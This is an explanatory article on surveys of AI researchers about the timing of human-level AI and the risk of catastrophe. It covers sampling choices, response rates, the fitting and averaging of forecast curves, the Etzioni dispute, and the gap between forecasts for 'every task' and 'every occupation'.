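# Surveys of machine learning researchers on AI progress and catastrophic risk

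## What the surveys ask and how answers become a forecast

Surveys of machine learning researchers ask people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) when they expect machines to match human abilities and how good or bad they expect the consequences to be. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems depend on it. Thousands of researchers have answered such surveys since 2012. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the "AI Impacts surveys"), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions.

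Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the paper on the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, that AI researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses because they know the technology and have watched it develop. They concede that researchers are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that steer AI. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, gives two further reasons to poll them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it threatening humanity's existence, and a poll can check that claim. Second, officials who decide whether to hurry or regulate a technology already rely on some guess about the future, and the open guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to decide. The first reason requires only that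 researchers report their views honestly, while the second requires them to be right at least somewhat more often than the officials.

Polls of this kind predate the current surveys. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The next notable polls came decades later and were smaller. Seth Baum and two colleagues questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level competence across a wide range of tasks. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University collected 35 replies at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Both polls reached only people who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject.

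### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed a broader range of people by polling four separate groups. AI Impacts then surveyed researchers who had published at the field's leading venues. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL), reports the largest survey in the table, covering more than 4,000 AI researchers.

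Two other projects assembled panels of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, surveys the same experts repeatedly and compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a round that began in April 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

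| Survey | Date | People invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Attendees of AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, 100 highly cited authors | 170 | 31% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | about 17% |
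| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Language-processing researchers | 480 (327 in the target group) | about 5% of the target group |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six publication venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Summer 2024 | AI researchers in industry, academia and government | 4,260 | 4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Since 2025 | AI experts, with superforecasters and the public for comparison | More than 300 experts | – |
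| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Published 2026 | Specialists in AI risk and governance | 272 | – |

A dash marks a panel that included several kinds of expert. The table omits the fourth AI Impacts survey, run in 2024, because its results were not yet available when Grace wrote in October 2025. The list is also not final, since Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, covered a new survey in November 2026.

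A survey's response rate depends partly on whether failed email addresses are counted. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organizers found addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 1,607 failed and 18,459 worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, which is 15% of the working addresses, or 14% of all the addresses.

Most findings also rest on fewer answers than the total number of respondents suggests. To cover more questions while keeping the questionnaire short, AI Impacts randomly assigned each person a subset of them, so most questions reached only part of the sample. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 1,714 answered the main question about human-level machines and 774 answered a closely related question about jobs. Because the assignment was random, the smaller groups should still resemble the whole sample, but their results are subject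 to more random error.

### What a respondent supplies

The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question about jobs concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to set aside work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A respondent could therefore expect FAOL in a year when most people still had jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

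AI Impacts asked about 39 narrower tasks in the same way, including folding laundry and coding a payment website from scratch. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could accomplish it in under a year if it chose to. Each respondent judged four tasks, yielding around 250 estimates per task.

Each respondent answers with three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents get fixed-probabilities questions, where they are given the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the years. The other half get fixed-years questions, where they are given the years (for HLMI, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and estimate the probabilities.

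The probabilities are degrees of belief, since history runs only once and there is no frequency to report. A researcher who gives HLMI a 30% chance by some year expects it about as strongly as drawing a red ball from an urn of 30 red balls and 70 white ones. A single answer is hard to prove wrong, because a 30% chance is compatible with either outcome. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the events someone gave a 30% chance happened about three times in ten.

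Three pairs of probability and year give much more information than one date. Someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years and someone who answers 18, 20 and 22 years both put even odds at 20 years, but the first is much less certain about the timing.

Organizers must then summarize hundreds of such answers, and the result can depend heavily on whether they use the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) or the mean (the sum divided by the number of answers). Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) tabulates raw figures from the 2023 survey. When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, respondents gave a median of 20 years and a mean of 1,310. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000. More than two thirds of the FAOL answers were between 20 and 200 years, so a small number of very large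 answers account for almost all of that mean.

Extreme answers distort an average of probabilities less than an average of years, because no probability can exceed 100%. Respondents asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years gave a median of 30% and a mean of 35%. This is much of the reason AI Impacts combines the answers by averaging probabilities and never years.

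### From three pairs to one curve

Half the sample named years and the other half named probabilities, so their answers can't be averaged directly. Answers from different surveys are also hard to compare, because "20 years from now" means a different calendar year each time. AI Impacts avoids both problems by converting each person's answers into a complete curve of probability over time.

The curve F(t) gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. It starts at zero and can only rise, and the respondent's three pairs are three points it should pass through. The analysts assume that it belongs to the gamma family, smooth curves that start at zero and can have a long tail. At time t, a gamma curve rises at a rate proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where k controls the shape and θ stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis. For each person, a computer searches for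 the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and those on the curve.

Next comes the averaging. For each year, the analysts take the height of every respondent's curve and compute the mean:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The resulting curve is the aggregate forecast, and a headline date is the year in which it reaches a chosen probability. For example, Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 because the averaged curve from the 2023 survey reaches 50% in that year.

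An example with two people shows how averaging the curves affects disagreement. Person A's curve reaches 50% in year 10 and 90% in year 20. Person B's curve reaches 6% in year 20 and 50% in year 100. The averaged curve is at (90 + 6) / 2 = 48% in year 20 and passes 50% at about year 22. But the average of the two people's own 50% dates is (10 + 100) / 2, or year 55.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The averaged curve gives the probability you would assign if you picked a respondent at random and adopted that person's beliefs. Early on, nearly all of that probability comes from A. Once A's curve flattens near 100%, further increases come almost entirely from B's, so the average doesn't reach 75% until year 100. The 2023 forecast for HLMI is similarly lopsided. It takes 16 years to rise from 20% (in 2031) to 50% (in 2047), and another 63 to reach 80% (in 2110).

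Averaging the curves also reduces the effect of extreme answers. Suppose B's whole curve were ten times as slow, reaching 50% in year 1,000. The average of the two 50% dates would jump from year 55 to year 505, while the averaged curve would cross 50% at around year 36. This is an advantage if B simply typed a large number, but not if B has good grounds for expecting such a long wait.

### The 2024 reanalysis

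Neither the gamma family nor the mean is the only possible choice. In December 2024 AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, which tested how much such choices matter, along with code that lets anyone repeat the exercise. He fitted other kinds of curve, averaged them differently and pooled the answers on HLMI and FAOL into one forecast. His preferred version and the earlier method, as he reran it, give these dates:

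| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For the 50% chance of FAOL, Grace and colleagues published 2116, slightly later than his rerun.)

The type of curve affected the forecast least, although the gamma family often fits badly. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The worst ones missed the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point. The poor fits are partly due to measuring fit by squared gaps, which treats the difference between 90% and 99.98% as small, even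 though the odds rise from 9:1 to roughly 7,000:1. Adamczewski tried a measure that penalizes such errors more heavily (log loss), and then "flexible" curves designed to pass through all three points. The aggregate forecast hardly changed in either case. He tentatively attributes this to most of the original fits being acceptable, but admits that he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

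The averaging method made more difference. One respected alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to confident predictions. If one forecast is 10% and another drops from 1% to 0.1%, their ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This method fails on these data because in almost any year many respondents' curves are practically at 0 or 100%, and a single such value can pull the whole result to that extreme.

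Adamczewski chose the median, which uses the height of the middle curve in each year. If the earlier example also included a person C who reaches 50% in year 40, the median forecast would cross 50% in year 40, however late B's date is. On the survey data, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean in the early years and higher ones in later years, so the forecast is more concentrated around its center. The dates for a 50% chance barely change. He rated the effect on the whole curve as high, and his confidence that the median is an improvement as very low.

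Neither the median nor the flexible curves shift the 50% point much, so his new date of 2073 must come almost entirely from pooling the two questions, which places the result between their separate answers. His 80% point, 2103, is earlier than in either of the old curves. Pooling alone could not cause that, and the change comes from using the median.

Pooling is therefore the decision that most affects the headline forecast, and it is open to dispute. Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same event, and that publishing two dates invites people to pick one. Of 20 works he checked that cite the 2023 results, seven gave a date for either milestone, and six of those gave only the earlier date, for HLMI. One objection is that if researchers give answers decades apart to two near-identical questions, they may have no settled opinion to average, and a date in between describes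 nobody's belief. Adamczewski accepts that the separate results should remain available. He also notes that the original analysis already pools answers to fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, which differ systematically too, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle would have to reject the published dates as well.

He was most confident about showing how widely respondents disagree, a change that does not alter any forecast date. The charts in the original papers surround the averaged curve with a narrow band, the 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey has measured the average. The band shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree with one another. The spread of opinion is much wider. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and by 2103 anywhere from 25% to 100%. For full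 automation of labor (FAOL) alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%.

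## Who counts as an expert

When researchers disagree this much, the average answer depends on which of them are surveyed. No register of AI experts exists, so organizers must draw up their own list of people to contact, called the sampling frame. People who attend conferences about human-level AI have probably thought harder about it than most, but many went because they already expected it. The most cited authors are eminent but older than the average academic. A list of everyone who published at a big conference last year gives a student with one paper the same weight as a famous professor.

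### Four groups, one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same short questionnaire to four very different groups, so their survey shows how much the choice of whom to survey can matter. Both were philosophers at Oxford University, and Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. They put their names on the invitation and told recipients that the results would be used in the book.

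Müller and Bostrom first wrote, in November 2012, to the 88 participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organized in Thessaloniki a year earlier. Most of them did no technical work, and many were skeptical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second group was 111 people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom had organized one of these and hosted the other, and they announced the poll at the meeting. In April 2013 they wrote to the mailing list of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which has about 250 members and admits only published researchers. In May 2013 they contacted the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. Anyone who belonged to two groups received one invitation, but their reply counted in both,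 so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer people.

The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do the work of "most human professions" no worse than an ordinary person does. This is easier to meet than the AI Impacts surveys' definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because they feared that familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" would put some people off. They later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most".

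Respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The dates below are medians.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
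| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These figures leave out everyone who ticked "never", which was two people for the 10% chance, seven for 50% and 28 (about one in six) for 90%. Counting those answers could only have made the dates later.

The groups largely agreed about timing. Their dates for a 50% chance are at most ten years apart, and three of the four fall between 2048 and 2050. But the date for the whole sample is 2040, the same as for attendees of the AGI conferences alone. These attendees were a fifth of the people invited but sent 42% of the replies, because they were by far the most likely to reply.

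Respondents also answered two questions that assumed high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years. They also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives medians in the first two columns of figures and means in the rest.

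| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 10% | 60% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
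| Most cited authors | 5% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The choice of whom to survey greatly affected the answers to these questions. The two conference groups put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, while the Greek researchers and the most cited authors put it at 6% and 8%. Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", but they also report that the vast majority of the AGI attendees did technical work. The more pessimistic groups didn't consist only of people who expected rapid progress, since the philosophy conference included many skeptics. Members of both groups had, however, chosen to attend a conference about the nature or future of AI.

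The paper's best-known result, a chance of about one in three that the outcome is bad or extremely bad, therefore depends heavily on who replied. The figure is 31% for the whole sample but 21% for the most cited authors. For existential catastrophe alone, weighting each group by how many people were invited rather than how many replied would lower the average from 18% to about 12%. The figures for the Greek researchers and the most cited authors are close to the mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes that Grace and colleagues found among conference authors in 2023.

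Some of those invited objected to the survey itself. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, called the questionnaire biased and refused to fill it in. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who did not reply thought differently. They wrote that they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

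### Etzioni's poll and the reply

By then people had been arguing for some time about who the real experts were. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes how critics first dismissed worries about AI as coming from internet cranks. After Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking voiced the same worries, the critics replied that nobody who worked in AI shared them.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, complained in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from opinion surveys. His article claimed that few of "the people who should really know" considered AI a threat to humanity. His own evidence was a poll of Fellows of the AAAI, a scholarly society for AI research that gives the title for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years.

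AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its Fellows a single anonymous question on Etzioni's behalf. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied, choosing among four answers. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never".

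Etzioni added the last two answers together and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Carmichael (2016) writes in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could have. One Fellow quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* expected it to take centuries, "But not never."

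Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years". They argued that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve attention now, as climate change does. They also denied that Bostrom had asked the wrong people, since more than half of the most cited authors who replied to him had given bad or extremely bad outcomes at least a 15% chance.

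That last figure is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on 29 replies and includes outcomes that are only "on balance bad". But Dafoe and Russell were right that the two polls are compatible. Someone with the median views of the most cited authors in 2013 would have given human-level machines an even chance by 2050, and superintelligence only a 5% chance of following within two years. Asked in 2016 when to expect superintelligence, that person would have had to tick "more than 25 years", which meant after 2041. The same goes for someone with the median views of the AGI attendees, the most bullish of the four groups, who gave human-level machines an even chance by 2040 and superintelligence a 15% chance of following within two years.

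The polls can't be compared on whether superintelligence will ever come, because Müller and Bostrom did not ask that, while a quarter of Etzioni's Fellows answered "never". The most cited authors they surveyed gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of human-level machines, and the other 50% covers both "later" and "never". Etzioni's answer options also recorded little of what the Fellows believed. A Fellow who gave superintelligence a 45% chance within 25 years and one who gave it 1% would both have ticked "more than 25 years".

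Etzioni answered in November 2016 that he and his critics still differed on many details. He apologized for quoting a Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He had already told Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. By then the dispute was more about urgency than about what experts believed.

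### From conference authors to company staff

The AI Impacts surveys sampled published machine learning researchers rather than people at futurist conferences or a short list of eminent names. In 2016 the organizers wrote to authors at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, two leading conferences in the field. Unlike Müller and Bostrom, they did not mention the survey's subject in the invitation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports that the respondents came from 43 countries and that 82% worked in academia. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought the new sample was a fairly good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field, because it did not over-represent people from futurist events. For a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the organizers contacted all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences.

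In 2023 AI Impacts added four publication venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR) to the two it had used in 2022, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the added venues are unlikely to explain why the forecasts changed between the two years. The comparison is weaker evidence about the views of people outside this research community, because all six venues publish the same broad kind of work.

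In 2017, Toby Walsh asked specialists in robotics and in AI a question almost identical to the one in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2065 among the roboticists and 2061 among the AI specialists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers. In both Walsh's poll and Müller and Bostrom's survey, the choice of group changed the median date by at most ten years.

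In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. A survey would therefore give an earlier forecast if the conferences it sampled attracted more authors from Asia, even if nobody changed their mind.

Lists of published authors also miss people who work on AI without publishing, such as engineers at companies that keep their methods secret. The University College London survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel drew on a wider mix of people. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, compared experts with the public. Its experts were people living in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences, including ones about business, policy and ethics, so some may never have trained a model. These experts were far more optimistic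 about AI than the public, but a sample chosen this way can't show how much of their optimism comes from technical knowledge.

The same difficulty is greater when all the respondents work for one company. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers said the same of their own work.

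Experience probably explains part of this gap. Among employees, 59% said that AI cut the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. People who get such good results from a tool have some reason to expect more from it. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, just as people who expected AGI were more likely to go to the Oxford conferences. Employees may also have money at stake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own its shares gain when investors expect rapid progress. The employees may still be right, but their near-unanimity is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 1,334 unconnected people would be.

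### Does publishing in AI qualify someone to forecast it?

Treating researchers' answers as a guide to the future, and not only as a record of what they believe, takes an argument with four premises:

1. People who have recently published at a leading venue understand how current AI systems work.
2. That understanding helps them judge how fast the systems will improve.
3. The arrival of human-level machines and its consequences depend mostly on technical matters of this kind.
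4. People who understand these matters can turn what they know into reasonably accurate probabilities.

The first premise is mostly true, although an expert on medical imaging may know little about language models. The third premise holds better for dates than for consequences. Progress depends on money and chip supply as well as on ideas, but AI Impacts removes some of these outside influences by telling respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted and to ignore whether anyone adopts the technology. Those instructions don't help with the question of whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe, because the answer depends partly on what governments and companies do, which machine learning researchers have no special training in predicting.

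Most critics attack the fourth premise, arguing that skill at research does not make someone a good forecaster. Researchers learn within days or weeks whether an experiment has worked, but hardly ever find out how good their 30-year predictions were, so they get little chance to improve. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, citing work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others in which specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects. They add that their respondents disagree too widely for many of them to be close to the truth.

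Defenders of the surveys argue that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. This works when people err in different directions, so that their errors cancel out. If a whole field shares a bias, the average will be biased too, however many people reply.

The obvious alternative is to ask superforecasters. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked both superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well that skill extends to forecasts for 2100. The AI experts know more about AI but have no comparable forecasting record, even over short periods.

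The survey by Müller and Bostrom allows a rough check of the second premise. They also asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, with multiple choices allowed. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by artificial neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. Over the following decade, large neural networks trained on huge datasets with fast hardware produced the leading AI systems, but six in ten respondents had not picked neural networks. Eminence did not seem to help either, since the only notable difference between the groups concerned whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), which 46% of the AGI attendees and none of the most cited authors chose.

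## How the wording of a question changes the predicted dates

Researchers from the same conferences, answering in the same month, give dates decades apart depending on the question's wording. AI Impacts could detect this because it wrote more than one version of its questions about human-level machines and randomly assigned respondents to them. Random assignment spreads optimists, senior professors and graduates of Asian universities about evenly across the versions, and more evenly as the groups get larger. If the groups' answers still differ by more than chance would produce, the version they read must be the reason. When the versions ask about the same thing, psychologists call the difference a framing effect.

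In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents expected machines to master every task long before machines could take over every job. Respondents who were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year also gave later forecasts than those who were asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability.

### Every task and every job

Most respondents answered a question about HLMI, which is reached when unaided machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group answered one about FAOL, which is reached when, "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, and nobody answered both. The table shows when the aggregate forecasts reach 10% and 50% probability, according to Grace and colleagues.

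| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

(For FAOL in 2016 the same paper also prints 2138, which fits the 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*.)

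Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023, so the earlier FAOL dates are the least precise figures in the table. But the 50% date for FAOL is at least 69 years later than the one for HLMI in every survey. The gap also appears at the 10% mark, where the dates depend less on extrapolation. In 2022 and 2023, FAOL was three and a half to four times as far away as HLMI at both the 10% and 50% marks.

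The dates are also in the wrong order. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks, such as a surgeon's diagnosing, cutting and stitching, or a single long and complicated task. If machines can do each task in a bundle better and more cheaply than people, it seems they can do the whole bundle better and more cheaply too. HLMI requires this of every task, and therefore of the tasks in every bundle. So on the day HLMI exists, every occupation should already be automatable. FAOL could come earlier than HLMI, because some tasks belong to no occupation and machines might still fail at one of those, but it could not come later. In terms of the curves:

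F_FAOL(t) ≥ F_HLMI(t) for every year t

In the 2023 answers, full automation of labor (FAOL) comes later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than earlier. The HLMI curve reaches a 50% probability in 2047, but in Adamczewski's rerun of the same method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

Two details of the wording make the later dates for FAOL stranger. FAOL requires only that suitable machines could be built, while the HLMI question is about when HLMI will exist, so FAOL should be the easier milestone. The definition of FAOL also refers to an occupation as a "task".

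The contradiction also appears when respondents consider one job at a time. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the people who got the FAOL question also gave dates for four single jobs. Respondents gave HLMI an even chance within 40 years, but the median answer for an even chance of automating one of those jobs, AI researcher, was 50 years. In 2023 the aggregate forecasts put HLMI earlier than the automation of both AI researchers and surgeons, which taken literally means that machines would do every task better than people before they could replace a surgeon.

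### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. They name several differences between the two sets of questions, and the published data allow a rough test of each.

The easiest explanation to test is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who expect a war or another catastrophe to halt research therefore have a reason to give FAOL a later date. But to produce a gap this large, they would have to think the catastrophe both likely and close. The 2023 forecast for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, while the one for FAOL reaches 10% only in 2037. Suppose respondents regarded the two milestones as the same event and thought a disruption would prevent it. The chance of FAOL by 2031 would then be 20% multiplied by the chance of no disruption before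 that year. For that chance to stay below 10%, a disruption within eight years would have to be more likely than not. Few researchers can have believed that in 2023, so the condition might explain a few years of the seven-decade gap but hardly all of it.

Respondents may also have pictured different things. "Full automation of labor" suggests a world in which people have stopped working, which would take longer to reach than inventing the machines. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) tried to prevent this reading by telling people in the FAOL group twice, and those in the HLMI group once, to consider feasibility and not adoption. The RAND report mentioned earlier still made this mistake, and respondents filling in a 15-minute survey, with less time to read the definition, could have made it too.

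Respondents may also have associated "task" with work at a screen and "occupation" with work that includes manual labor, and so expected FAOL to require better robots. The answers about single jobs count against this. In 2016 respondents expected truck drivers and shop assistants to be replaced first, and AI researchers, who do hardly any manual work, to be replaced last of the four jobs in the question. In 2023 Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents had named as likely to be among the last automated. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sport with 39. Some of these jobs need skilled hands, but most of them mainly involve thinking and judgment.

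That pattern fits better with the idea that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. A researcher has to choose which question is worth a year's work, notice when a result looks wrong and take the blame if it is. These are tasks too, and HLMI covers them, but a respondent may take "task" to mean something short and well specified, like folding laundry or writing a school essay, both of which appear in the same survey. The 2023 survey also asked about a task and a job that nearly match. Respondents expected machines to be able to carry out a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference before HLMI, and to replace AI researchers after it. The criteria differ, however, because a task counts as feasible if one top laboratory could do it, while a job counts as automatable only if machines do it better and more cheaply than people.

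If this is the explanation, respondents may have sincerely forecast different events for the two dates. Citing the HLMI date as the time when machines could replace all human workers would then misreport what they meant.

The questions that came before FAOL probably matter as well. In 2022 the HLMI question was the first in the survey. The FAOL group instead began with truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and say when that would happen. Only after this did they reach FAOL. Someone who has just named a very hard job and dated it can't sensibly give an earlier date for all jobs together, and the 2016 medians suggest that people carried their answer over:

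| Median answers, 2016 | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An occupation among the last to be automated | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| FAOL | 50 years | 90 years | 200 years |
| HLMI | 15 years | 40 years | 100 years |

The HLMI group received no such prompt to look for the hardest case. If that explains why the FAOL dates are later, the FAOL answers might be better considered, because "every task" includes the hard cases whether or not a respondent thinks of them. They might equally be too late, if dwelling on one hard example makes automation in general seem further off. But the question about the last job can't fully explain the gap, because before reaching it, the FAOL group had already given AI researchers a later date than the HLMI group gave HLMI. Judging four jobs side by side may also have had an effect, for example by leading people to spread their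 answers out.

The remaining possibility is a pure framing effect, in which respondents have one vague expectation about human-level machines and give different numbers depending on the wording. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey provides a third estimate to compare. It asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what share of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Someone who had seen half the distance covered in ten years would, at that rate, see the rest covered in another ten. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the survey's 24 years for HLMI than to its 93 years for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because it estimates when a typical area might reach human level, and neither milestone is reached until the slowest area gets there.

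An experiment could decide between most of these explanations. The surveys so far have changed the key word, the condition about disruption and the preceding questions all at once. Organizers could instead vary each one separately, using "every task" or "every occupation", with or without the condition, and with or without the preceding questions about a series of jobs, which makes eight versions. About 2,500 people answered one of the two questions in 2023. The same number would give each version more than 300 answers, three times as many as the FAOL question received in 2016.

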